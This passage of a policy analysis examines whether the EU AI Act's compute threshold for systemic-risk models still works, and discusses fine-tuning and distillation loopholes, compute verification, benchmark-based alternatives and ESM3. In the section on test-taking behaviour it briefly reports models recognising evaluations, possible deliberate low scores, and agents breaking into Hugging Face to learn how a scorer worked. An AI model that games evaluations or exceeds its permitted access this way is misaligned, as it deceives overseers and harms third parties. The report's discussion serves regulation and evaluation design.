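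Monitoring continues after release because the guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after pre-training as work on the same model. Several rounds of updates could therefore push a model over the threshold long after its launch. This reading goes somewhat beyond Recital 111, which refers to work done "prior to deployment". It prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by releasing a model early and finishing its training later, but a provider could dispute it in court.

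Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission made the limit relative because modifying a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the extra duties for its version and must notify the Commission.

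This one-third rule excludes some surprising cases. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a company could add 1.2 × 10^25, more than the whole threshold, without becoming a provider. Or one company might publish a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another might add 2 × 10^24. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25, but on the usual reading neither would have to notify, because the second company added less than a third of the original compute and the first had no part in the additional training. The Commission calls the one-third test "indicative", so it could still treat the second company as a provider if the model changed significantly.

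Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggested a stricter test, which would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They based this figure on the smallest amount of extra training that measurably improves a model in general. They used a scaling law in which the error at predicting text is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15, and took a 2% fall in error as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. That fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute, or about 15% more. They wrote the proposal for a US executive order that has since been revoked, and thought that the AI Act probably counted fine-tuning already.

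By the same law, the Commission's one-third rule corresponds to a fall of about 4%. The higher figure is defensible because a change can be detectable without being significant. But neither figure predicts particular skills well. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning with about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%.

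### Capability that the count misses

Distillation is the most obvious way to get a capable model with a low compute count. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student benefits from the computation that went into the teacher. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best students performed as well as ordinary models while using 60% less compute. Other studies found larger savings, and Pistillo and Villalobos adopt a tenfold reduction as their rough upper estimate. They make similar estimates for two methods of reusing earlier models in reinforcement learning.

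A company could exploit this by training a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, never releasing it, and selling a student trained with 5 × 10^24. The guidelines, which were published after the paper, exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total. They may still cover the teacher itself, because under them a model counts as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes essential to a product for others. The Commission could argue that making the student is such a process, but it is unclear whether that argument would work once the student is finished and the teacher is no longer in use.

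Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. One is to apply the stricter rules to any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold. This would be simple, but it would also cover tiny models that run on a phone and are far from the frontier. The other is to lower the threshold for student models to match the compute saved, to 10^24 FLOP if the saving is tenfold. This is more proportionate, but the reduction depends heavily on the technique. The 60% saving would give a threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

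They propose a similar discount for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then continues training. They suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious, because studies have found that expansion saves 20% to 76% of the compute. The guidelines already count the compute used to produce the original weights, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into two stages that each fall below it, but they do not adjust for the compute that expansion saves.

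Compute used to answer requests is harder to count. A model can produce better answers by reasoning for longer, or by trying many solutions and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, the effect continues well beyond that range. The two propose converting the extra compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally need about 10^11 operations per request. If its developer used 10^15 operations instead, the model would count as one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

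Computation during use can substitute for training compute, but the conversion rate between them is a poor basis for a legal test. It varies by task, and the paper gives its example only as an illustration. Customers can often choose how long a model reasons, so the same model could fall on either side of the threshold depending on who was using it. Pistillo and Villalobos thought that the cost per request might limit reliance on computation during use, though reasoning models have since become common. Erben and colleagues exclude this computation because it happens downstream of the developer, but they count the same techniques when a developer uses them in training.

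### Checking what providers report

The AI Office also needs a way to check the numbers providers report. According to Erben and colleagues, the easiest is to compare a provider's hardware and architecture estimates with each other, and perhaps with a third estimate based on electricity use. They would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong. The AI Office can already request the information it would need. This check could expose a provider that reported 2 × 10^24 for a model trained with 5 × 10^25, but it could not determine whether the true figure was 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25. A provider could also evade the check by falsifying the inputs to both calculations consistently.

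Cloud companies could provide independent evidence, since they record which customers use large groups of connected chips and for how long. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, some AI developers own or are closely tied to their cloud company, and a developer could split its training among several cloud companies. The Commission would probably need foreign governments to cooperate, or would have to rely on developers voluntarily asking their cloud companies to confirm their figures.

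Finding unreported training runs requires other methods. Cloud companies could be required to identify their largest customers, as banks are under money-laundering rules, or the AI Office could keep a register of large computing clusters. The office could also look for models that perform far better than expected from their reported compute, although an efficient training method would produce the same pattern. Employees may be the best source of information about deliberate concealment, and the AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protection to them. Chips that securely record the computations they perform would give stronger assurance, but the technology does not exist yet.

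### Which legal instrument the counting rules need

The Commission can change its guidelines quickly. It opened a consultation on them in April 2025 and published the final text less than three months later. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the texts and shows that the Commission raised its figure for what counts as a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP in that time. The systemic-risk threshold is in the Act itself, but a counting rule that left out half of the training operations would in effect double it.

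Two groups of court cases bear on the limits of the Commission's power. On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fees of Facebook and Instagram (Meta, case T-55/24) and TikTok (T-58/24). The Digital Services Act bases the fee on a platform's average number of monthly users in the Union, and the Commission had set out its counting method in the implementing decisions addressed to the companies. The court held that the method was an essential and indispensable part of determining the fee, and that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. It kept the decisions in effect temporarily to let the Commission correct the mistake, and the Commission said it would adopt the missing act. General Court judgments can be appealed, so this reasoning carries less weight than a Court of Justice ruling would.

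Counting training compute resembles counting users under the Digital Services Act in that the method can determine a company's obligations. But that Act specifically provides for a delegated act on counting users, while the nearest equivalent in the AI Act, Article 53(5), covers technical documentation, not classification. The guidelines are also explicitly non-binding, whereas the fee decisions bound the platforms directly.

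The Commission would be more open to legal challenge if it fined a company for failing to notify a model that exceeded 10^25 FLOP only because of a rule in the annex, such as the one on discarded synthetic data. The company could cite the Meta and TikTok judgments to argue that the rule belonged in a delegated act. The Commission could answer that it was applying Article 51(2) directly and that the annex only explained how it interprets that article. This answer is fairly strong for synthetic data, which Recital 111 mentions, and weaker for a rule with no basis in the Act.

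The EU courts could annul some counting rules even if the Commission adopted them by delegated act, as Dyson's challenge to the energy-labelling rules for vacuum cleaners showed (case T-544/13 RENV). An EU directive required energy labels to inform buyers about a product's consumption during use. In 2013 the Commission adopted a delegated act under which laboratories tested vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container, although suction can fall as the container fills. The General Court dismissed Dyson's challenge, but in 2017 the Court of Justice held that consumption during use was an essential element of the directive and sent the case back. In November 2018 the General Court annulled the delegated act because the test did not come as close as possible to actual conditions of use, and the Commission did not appeal.

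Dyson suggests that a counting rule under the AI Act must measure the cumulative computation used for a model's training, as Article 51(2) specifies. A delegated act that counted only pre-training would resemble the empty-container test and would probably fail for the same reason. The exception for public synthetic data is easier to defend, because the EU courts accepted in Dyson that a test method must also give valid results, and nobody can count computation whose origin they cannot trace. The analogy is limited because "cumulative" is vaguer than "during use" and leaves the Commission more discretion.

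Pistillo and Villalobos's proposals would need different legal instruments. A lower threshold for distilled or expanded models would change the threshold for one type of model, so the Commission would need to use Article 51(3). Adding computation during use to the total would need a new law, because that computation is not part of training. For the existing rules, the safest course would be a delegated act under Article 53(5) that sets a standard method for reporting compute, with guidelines for new techniques. Even then, a provider could argue that a method designed for documentation does not determine how the Commission classifies its model.

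## Adding benchmarks and other indicators

A capability test might catch a capable model that a count of training operations misses, such as a small student model distilled from a large teacher. Article 51(3) lets the Commission supplement the AI Act's benchmarks and indicators. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) published six external studies that provide some of the groundwork, including the one on compute by Erben and colleagues. Four others cover general capability, harmful behaviour, generality and the number of users. Each of these four describes a way to measure its subject, but none recommends a cut-off that the Commission could copy into a delegated act.

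### What a legal test has to settle

Developers routinely publish benchmark scores, but they choose the test conditions themselves. If a score is to impose duties on companies, every company has to obtain it in the same way. A delegated act would have to settle at least six points:

- which tasks make up the test, down to the version, because corrections to the tasks change the scores;
- which score counts, as a number or by reference to a named model, and how to combine several attempts;
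- which tools the model may use, and how much time or text it may spend on each task;
- who runs the test, and whose result prevails if two testers disagree;
- when the test takes place, and whether the provider must repeat it after an update;
- how the Commission replaces the tasks, and what happens to models classified under the old ones.

### A composite score from several benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) covers most of these points and suggests a basket of six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GPQA-Diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH has mathematics problems (the proposal uses only the hardest level), and HumanEval has short programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test models as agents that use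 tools to work through longer tasks, the first in software repair and the second in machine-learning engineering. Because these two are expensive to run, the proposal would use only part of each, for instance 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

To combine the scores, Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. They ran the first four benchmarks on 33 models, put the results on a common scale and treated the first weighted sum as a measure of general capability:

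Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which gives a combined score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The study uses this score as its cut-off, but only as an example. The regulator would choose the reference model, and according to the study, o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice by July 2025.

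A weak model would not have to take every test. In the study's illustrative figures, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro takes no further tests, and the next step requires 40% on GPQA-Diamond and 45% on MATH. The study also specifies that models get no worked examples, may reason in writing before they answer, and take most of the question sets three times. Agents get a command line, Python and a code-editing tool.

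The first weighted sum accounts for 69% of the variation between models, so a single score leaves out nearly a third of it. But the ranking is fairly stable. Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points and compared the old and new rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.97, and it was still at least 0.91 when they removed any one benchmark. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

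That conclusion is too generous for a legal test, which depends on how models near the cut-off rank. Mistral Large missed GPT-4o's score by 0.05. Four more correct answers on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, would have put it on the other side of the cut-off.

The study also describes its example as a proof of concept with known failures. Earlier research consistently found one to three dominant components, but according to the study, changes in the set of models and benchmarks can make these components less stable and harder to interpret. The study does not assess whether the method is suitable for classification under Article 51.

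### A sample rule

A delegated act based on this method might read, in plain words:

> A general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as the reference model on the listed tasks. The provider tests the finished model with the listed tools and limits before release and after each major update. The AI Office may repeat the test with undisclosed tasks of the same kind, and the higher result counts. A task set expires once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. The Commission reviews the tasks and the reference model every year.

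The expiry condition is Hobbhahn and colleagues' definition of a saturated benchmark. The table applies the rule to seven of their 33 models, using first GPT-4o and then o1-preview, an early version of o1, as the reference model.

| Model | Composite score | Reference: GPT-4o (0.99) | Reference: o1-preview (2.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | In | In |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | In | Out |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | In | Out |
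| GPT-4o | 0.99 | In | Out |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | Out | Out |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | Out | Out |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.66 | Out | Out |

Nine of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities if GPT-4o is the reference, but only two do if the reference is o1-preview. The choice of reference model therefore matters far more than the statistics, and the Commission would have to justify it by showing which models were the most advanced at the time.

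The rule does catch efficient models when the reference is low enough. Qwen2.5-72B passes the test but probably falls below the compute threshold. It has 72 billion parameters, so by the architecture formula it would exceed 10^25 FLOP only with more than 23 trillion training tokens, about 50% more than Llama 3.1 405B used. Llama 3.1 405B fails the test but exceeds the threshold, so the presumption would still cover it, although its provider could use the low score in a rebuttal.

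DeepSeek-R1 shows how a careless test condition can make the rule fail. It is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, yet it came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Its 50% on MMLU-Pro would not have passed the first step. The score for Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, looks too high. It supposedly got 73% on the hardest MATH problems, against GPT-4o's 48%. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that there may be more special cases, and they estimated a few missing values. A regulator would need much cleaner data and a rule that a test counts only if the model had enough tokens to finish its answers.

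The study's stepwise version is also unclear about whether a model has to fail both GPQA-Diamond and MATH, or only one of them, to be excused from the remaining tests. The ambiguity affects Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 36% on GPQA-Diamond, below the minimum of 40%, and 45.2% on MATH, just above the minimum of 45%.

The problem of task sets expiring is harder to fix through drafting. If a set expired before a new one was ready, the Commission would have no valid test for the seven or eight months that a new delegated act takes. The old set should therefore stay in force until it is replaced. Hobbhahn and colleagues want updates every six months, which is faster than the procedure allows. The Commission could let the AI Office replace tasks using a method set out in the act, but that raises the same doubt about scrutiny as a formula for the compute threshold.

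### Saturation and faulty tasks

Even a very hard benchmark may soon be saturated. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated. If a delegated act had taken eight of those fourteen months, the benchmark would have been useful for only six months afterwards. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025, five months before their study came out.

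A composite index can stay in use even as its tests are replaced. Ho and colleagues' capability scale, for example, links benchmarks through models tested on several of them, so harder tests can replace old ones without a new scale. The Commission could then set the cut-off relative to the current best model. Since the best score on that scale rises by about 0.55 a year, a cut-off 0.55 below the best would cover models up to about a year behind. A relative cut-off fits the relative definition in Article 3(64) better than a fixed score, but a competitor's release could change a provider's status, as it could under a compute threshold tied to the largest training run.

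Some benchmark tasks are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote only correct code could score as low as 84%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

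Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the effective maximum score of a benchmark with faulty tasks. An independent audit before adoption would be safer, along with a procedure for recalculating the cut-off after each correction, since a score of 60% on the old version of a test may correspond to 75% on the new one. If the Commission kept using a test after someone had published its errors, a provider could compare its case to the titanium dioxide case, which the Commission lost because it had relied on a flawed calculation.

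### Dependence on the test setup

A model's benchmark score can depend as much on the software around it as on the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two results from the same day: Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. If the legal cut-off for systemic risk were 80%, Astra would have met it only with the second.

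Prescribing one setup for everyone, as Hobbhahn and colleagues do, makes scores comparable, but it understates the capabilities of models that work best with other tools, and customers will use the better tools anyway. The act could require one result with the standard setup and one with the setup that the provider offers its customers, and count the higher. This takes more testing but gives a better estimate of what the model can do.

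### Test-taking behaviour and leaked tasks

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described an extreme case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and METR judged that they did so mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

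For classification, the danger is a score that is too low, whether the model or its developer causes it. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to deter developers, since a low score on a famous benchmark looks bad to customers. They also propose that if the regulator gets a substantially better result using the provider's stated methods, the regulator's result should prevail. Varying the wording and format of the tasks would also help, although a capable model might still recognise a test.

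Training on test data can have the opposite effect, raising a model's score above its actual ability and placing it in the systemic-risk class by mistake. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training. The usual solution is to keep the tasks hidden, but Hobbhahn and colleagues also want them to be public so that providers can test themselves. The Commission could publish one set for self-assessment while the AI Office keeps a second, equally difficult set hidden for checks. The office would have to run the hidden set on well-isolated machines, as the Hugging Face incident suggests, or have independent laboratories do so.

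### Scores that exist only after training

A provider can estimate compute before training starts, but it cannot run benchmarks until there is a model to test. Capability forecasts are a weak substitute, since Hobbhahn and colleagues describe predicting capabilities from scaling laws as still elusive.

Under a benchmark rule, the two weeks for notifying the Commission would usually start only once the provider had its test result. A provider that tested late could release the model almost immediately afterwards, so the rule should require a test some weeks before release. It could also require a test on an intermediate version once training is, for example, 80% complete. The compute threshold would still give the earliest warning for large models, and benchmarks would mainly identify efficient models that fall below it.

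### Benchmarks for harmful behaviour

General capability is an imperfect indicator of risk. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a very capable model need not be very risky, and that a model below the frontier might still help with a cyberattack. He proposes a "dual trigger" that combines general capability with a demonstrated tendency to cause specific harms.

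Under Vanschoren's proposal, all general-purpose models would first take cheap capability tests, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in simulated conversations. A model that scored low and showed no warning signs would normally need no further testing. Models that scored above a minimum level, or were intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would go on to targeted tests on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Vanschoren gives no number for the minimum and would leave it to an expert group.

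Tests for cybersecurity are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One manipulation test has an AI model try to talk another into handing over money. AILuminate, a benchmark designed to elicit dangerous or illegal answers, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. Vanschoren adds that language models wrote many of the existing test questions, which can make them unreliable. He also notes that thorough testing is expensive and cannot replace human experts who probe a model for weaknesses.

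He also expects fixed tests to become obsolete, as one on his list, METR's time horizon, already has. It measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working hours, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by then.

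Only some of these tests fit Article 51(1)(a), which concerns capabilities. A delegated act could use a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack, because that measures capability. How often the model refuses to help with an attack depends on its safeguards. A leading model that always refuses still has its capabilities, and never refusing does not make a small model as capable as the most advanced ones. Refusal rates are therefore better used as evidence in a rebuttal.

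### Measuring generality

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether a model is general-purpose, not whether it poses systemic risk. It selects four abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

Their method uses more than 16,000 tasks. A language model follows written criteria to rate how much of each ability every task demands. The tested model's level in an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The calculation leaves out tasks that demand more of another ability than of the one being measured, so that a failure in reasoning, for example, does not count as poor comprehension. The simplest overall measure is the average of these levels.

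Burden and colleagues do not prescribe a cut-off, but they test several and describe 4.0 as a good match for what regulators would expect. At 4.0, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters qualifies as general-purpose (4.13), while GPT-4o (3.90) and Llama 3.1 405B (3.73) do not. Burden and colleagues name GPT-4o as a model that this cut-off would capture, but their own table contradicts this. No court would readily accept that GPT-4o is not a general-purpose model, so the cut-off would have to be lower. At 3.5, both large models would qualify, but so would a distilled model with 7 billion parameters.

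The study also suggests calibrating the scale to people, so that level 3 would mean a task that one person in 1,000 can do. This becomes impractical at the top, because confirming that one person in 100,000 can do a task would take roughly 100,000 test subjects. The upper levels would have to be extrapolated, and results would vary with the subjects' education. The study also acknowledges that other choices of abilities are defensible, that providers near the cut-off might game the scale, and that regulators would have to recalibrate it regularly.

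The scale is the most useful part of this work for Article 51(3). It rates tasks by difficulty, so the Commission could replace saturated tasks without changing the legal threshold. A high score alone would not show systemic risk, because a model can be general without being among the most advanced.

### The number of users

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote. They are concerned about bias. If a model slants its answers on a political question, it has little effect on society with a thousand users but may have a large effect with millions, even if the model is far from the frontier. They think such harm is almost certainly happening already,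 though it is probably less severe than the harm the most capable models might cause.

Under their proposal, companies that make models available would report three monthly figures for each model:

- registered users of a chat service or similar interface who sent more than a set number of requests;
- internet addresses that did the same without registering;
- customers who sent more than a set number of requests through the programming interface.

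Only companies above a certain number of users would have to report. Röttger and colleagues expect this threshold to be in the thousands, which would cover hundreds of companies. They think reach should matter for systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. They don't set either number exactly, because nobody yet knows how many users each model has in the Union. Reporting would have to start several months before the Commission chose a cut-off.

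The counts would be rough. One customer of the programming interface may run an app with a million users, so the app's operator would have to report as well. People who use the same model through two services would be counted twice, although according to the study this would probably matter little. The study rejects surveys because few people know which model they are using, and download figures because they are a poor measure of use. It does not examine whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

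The study counts users of each exact model, so a provider that replaced its model every few months could split a large audience among several versions. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions built on the same pre-training run as one model, and their users should be counted together.

A delegated act could use reach as an indicator only to support other evidence of high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues note that a criterion based solely on reach would shift attention to widely used but weaker models and require the AI Office to develop expertise in social effects as well as dangerous capabilities.

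### The case of ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. It is a good test for all these indicators because it differs from a chatbot in almost every respect. Given partial information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, it fills in the rest. Biohub's *ESM3* describes how researchers used the models to create a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one.

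Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the strictest rules should apply to ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They say that these ratings are subjective and that no experiment has confirmed them. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to the real-world risk.

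The paper appears to give the wrong training compute for the model it treats as most worrying. It attributes 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, whereas Biohub gives a figure of over 10^24 FLOP for the largest, which has 98 billion. The architecture formula supports Biohub. One pass through the 771 billion training tokens listed in EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* takes about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the small model, so reaching the paper's figure would have required about 165 passes. The small model's training compute was therefore probably below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rule of thumb for general-purpose models. Its developer also removed data on viruses and some proteins from dangerous organisms before training, which should make the model less useful for an attack.

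The indicators under Article 51(3) can apply to ESM3 only if it is a general-purpose AI model. The guidelines' test is whether a model can generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 can do neither. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically for physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Act is less clear, since Recital 98 treats a model with a billion parameters and broad training data as general, and ESM3 performs many tasks within biology. The table shows what each indicator would do if they are right.

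| Indicator | Would it catch ESM3? | What else it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Only the largest version | Language models far behind the frontier, such as one with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens |
| Composite score on language, mathematics and coding | No | Efficient language models |
| Millions of users | Very unlikely | Popular chatbots, including weak ones |
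| At least a billion parameters | Yes, every version | Almost every current language model |
| Leading performance on biological sequences | Probably the largest version | Other protein models, including tools for developing medicines |
| Ability to design harmful proteins | Unknown | Language models with strong biological skills |

Performance on biological sequences is the most precise of the indicators that would probably work. Qureshi and colleagues mention AlphaFold, RFdiffusion and ProtGPT2 as models in the same legal gap, so this indicator might also cover them, along with much harmless research. A test of whether a model can design harmful sequences would measure the danger more directly, but running it could produce dangerous information, and the open version of ESM3 might do poorly on it because of the data left out of its training.

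Either indicator would also have to fit the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64). ESM3 may be better at designing proteins than the most advanced language models, but it cannot answer a simple question. If the definition requires comparing models ability by ability, ESM3 could qualify, but so could any specialised model that leads its field and counts as general-purpose. If it requires comparing their capabilities as a whole, ESM3 falls far short. The second reading better fits a class meant for the most advanced general-purpose models.

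Qureshi and colleagues consider four remedies. The Commission could read the definition of a general-purpose model more broadly and designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b), which they call the easiest short-term solution. Annex XIII supports this option because it lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. The Commission could also drop the language criterion from its guidelines or replace it with a test of generality within a field, though a versatile weather model might also pass that test. Parliament and the Council could amend the Act so that a model could count as a systemic risk without being general-purpose. Finally, the Union could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or the proposed Biotech Act.

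Of these, rules written for biological models seem the best fit. They could base access conditions on what a model can design, whatever its size, and would not require the Commission to broaden the meaning of "general-purpose" so far that it covered specialised tools in every other field.

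## What has happened to the threshold since 2023 and what delay costs

By early December 2026, three years after the negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP, the Commission had neither changed the threshold nor added benchmarks to it. The Commission's online edition of the Act labels every passage that the Digital Omnibus amended, and Article 51 had no such label on 23 November 2026. The Commission does not seem to have published a draft delegated act or a consultation on the threshold either. It normally publishes a draft for four weeks before adopting it, so a new threshold is unlikely before 2027.

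### From the first doubts to enforcement

The Commission's spokesperson acknowledged the problem to Out-Law in spring 2025, and in July the Commission seemed close to acting. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission planned to brief member states about an update at the 18 September meeting of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate on the Act.

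France and Germany had been pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has one, so they presumably wanted something more usable than the exceptional procedure in Article 52. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of digital rules because it could change the threshold by delegated act without reopening the law.

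No draft followed, whatever the member states heard in September. In October the Joint Research Centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommended a threshold of 10^26. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which did not change the threshold.

The next sign of the Commission's intentions is ambiguous. In February 2026 the regulatory news service MLex saw an internal list of the secondary legislation that the Commission wanted to prioritise that year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, described the priorities as procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) and the AI Office's role in market surveillance. The criteria for designating systemic-risk models were among the items that the Commission had put off. But the headline of LexisNexis' summary of the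 same list, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), includes "compute-threshold review" among the priorities.

Both accounts can be right, because the Commission changes the designation criteria and the threshold under separate powers. It could have postponed the criteria and still planned to review the threshold. But a review might leave the threshold unchanged, and LexisNexis adds that it was uncertain whether the postponed items could still be adopted in 2026. The list is therefore weak evidence that the Commission was going to change the threshold. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

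Parliament and the Council could have changed the compute threshold themselves while they negotiated the Omnibus. As legislators, they were not bound by the limits on delegated acts, and France and Germany both had a vote in the Council. But the law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 left Article 51 unchanged. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models.

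The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and began enforcing the rules with the 2023 threshold. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq.

Since then, political attention seems to have moved from the threshold to enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the AI Board's meeting of 18 November, which included a review of technological developments but apparently no item on the threshold. It also describes an open letter to the Union's heads of government from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories' demands include full use of the Commission's enforcement powers and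 the capacity to verify what providers claim about their compute. Uuk lists no demand for a new threshold.

### Where the time went

Regulatory lag is the time the Commission takes to notice that the technology has changed, decide to act, and complete the procedure, plus the time companies are given to adapt. The table shows these four parts for the compute threshold.

| Part of the lag | When | Length |
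|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | Between July 2024 and spring 2025 | Ten months at most |
| Deciding to act | Since spring 2025 | More than a year and a half, with no decision yet |
| Preparing and completing the act | Not publicly begun | Seven or eight months, or about three more with an extension |
| Giving companies time to adapt | Not begun | None needed for a higher number, several months for a lower one |

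The starting date is debatable, because compute was already growing when the negotiators chose the threshold. July 2024 is a reasonable choice, since probably only a handful of models had passed the threshold by then. May 2025 is another possibility, because by then the threshold would have had to rise to 10^26 to keep pace with the largest runs. If we count from May 2025, the Commission noticed the problem almost as soon as it arose.

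The decision has taken the longest by either measure. If the Commission had begun preparing a delegated act on the day of the September 2025 meeting, a new threshold could have been in force by mid-May 2026. With an extension, it would have been in force by mid-August, about two weeks after enforcement began. The length of the procedure therefore does not explain why the Commission started enforcing the rules with an old threshold.

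Waiting may have been reasonable, though. The largest known training run barely grew in this period. Grok 4, which still held the record in July 2026, used less than 10% more compute than Grok-3 had in February 2025. The Commission might have concluded from this that growth in frontier training compute had paused. It also had conflicting evidence on how fast algorithmic efficiency was improving, and with a higher threshold it would have lost early notice of many training runs.

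These are reasons to keep 10^25 for a while, but they don't explain why the Commission did not publish a decision to keep it. With such a decision, companies would have known what to plan for, and a company or government that disagreed could have contested the Commission's stated reasons. Without one, a company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has had to guess whether the presumption would still cover its model at release.

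### How many models have passed 10^25

The number of models above the threshold has risen to several dozen, from at most four that Hacker knew of in December 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) found that by July 2024 one developer had officially reported a model at this level, Inflection-2. Outsiders had estimated that Gemini Ultra, GPT-4 and Inflection-2.5 had also passed the threshold, and there might have been a handful more. Inflection-2's reported training compute is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so it may only have reached the threshold, while Article 51(2) requires a model to exceed it.

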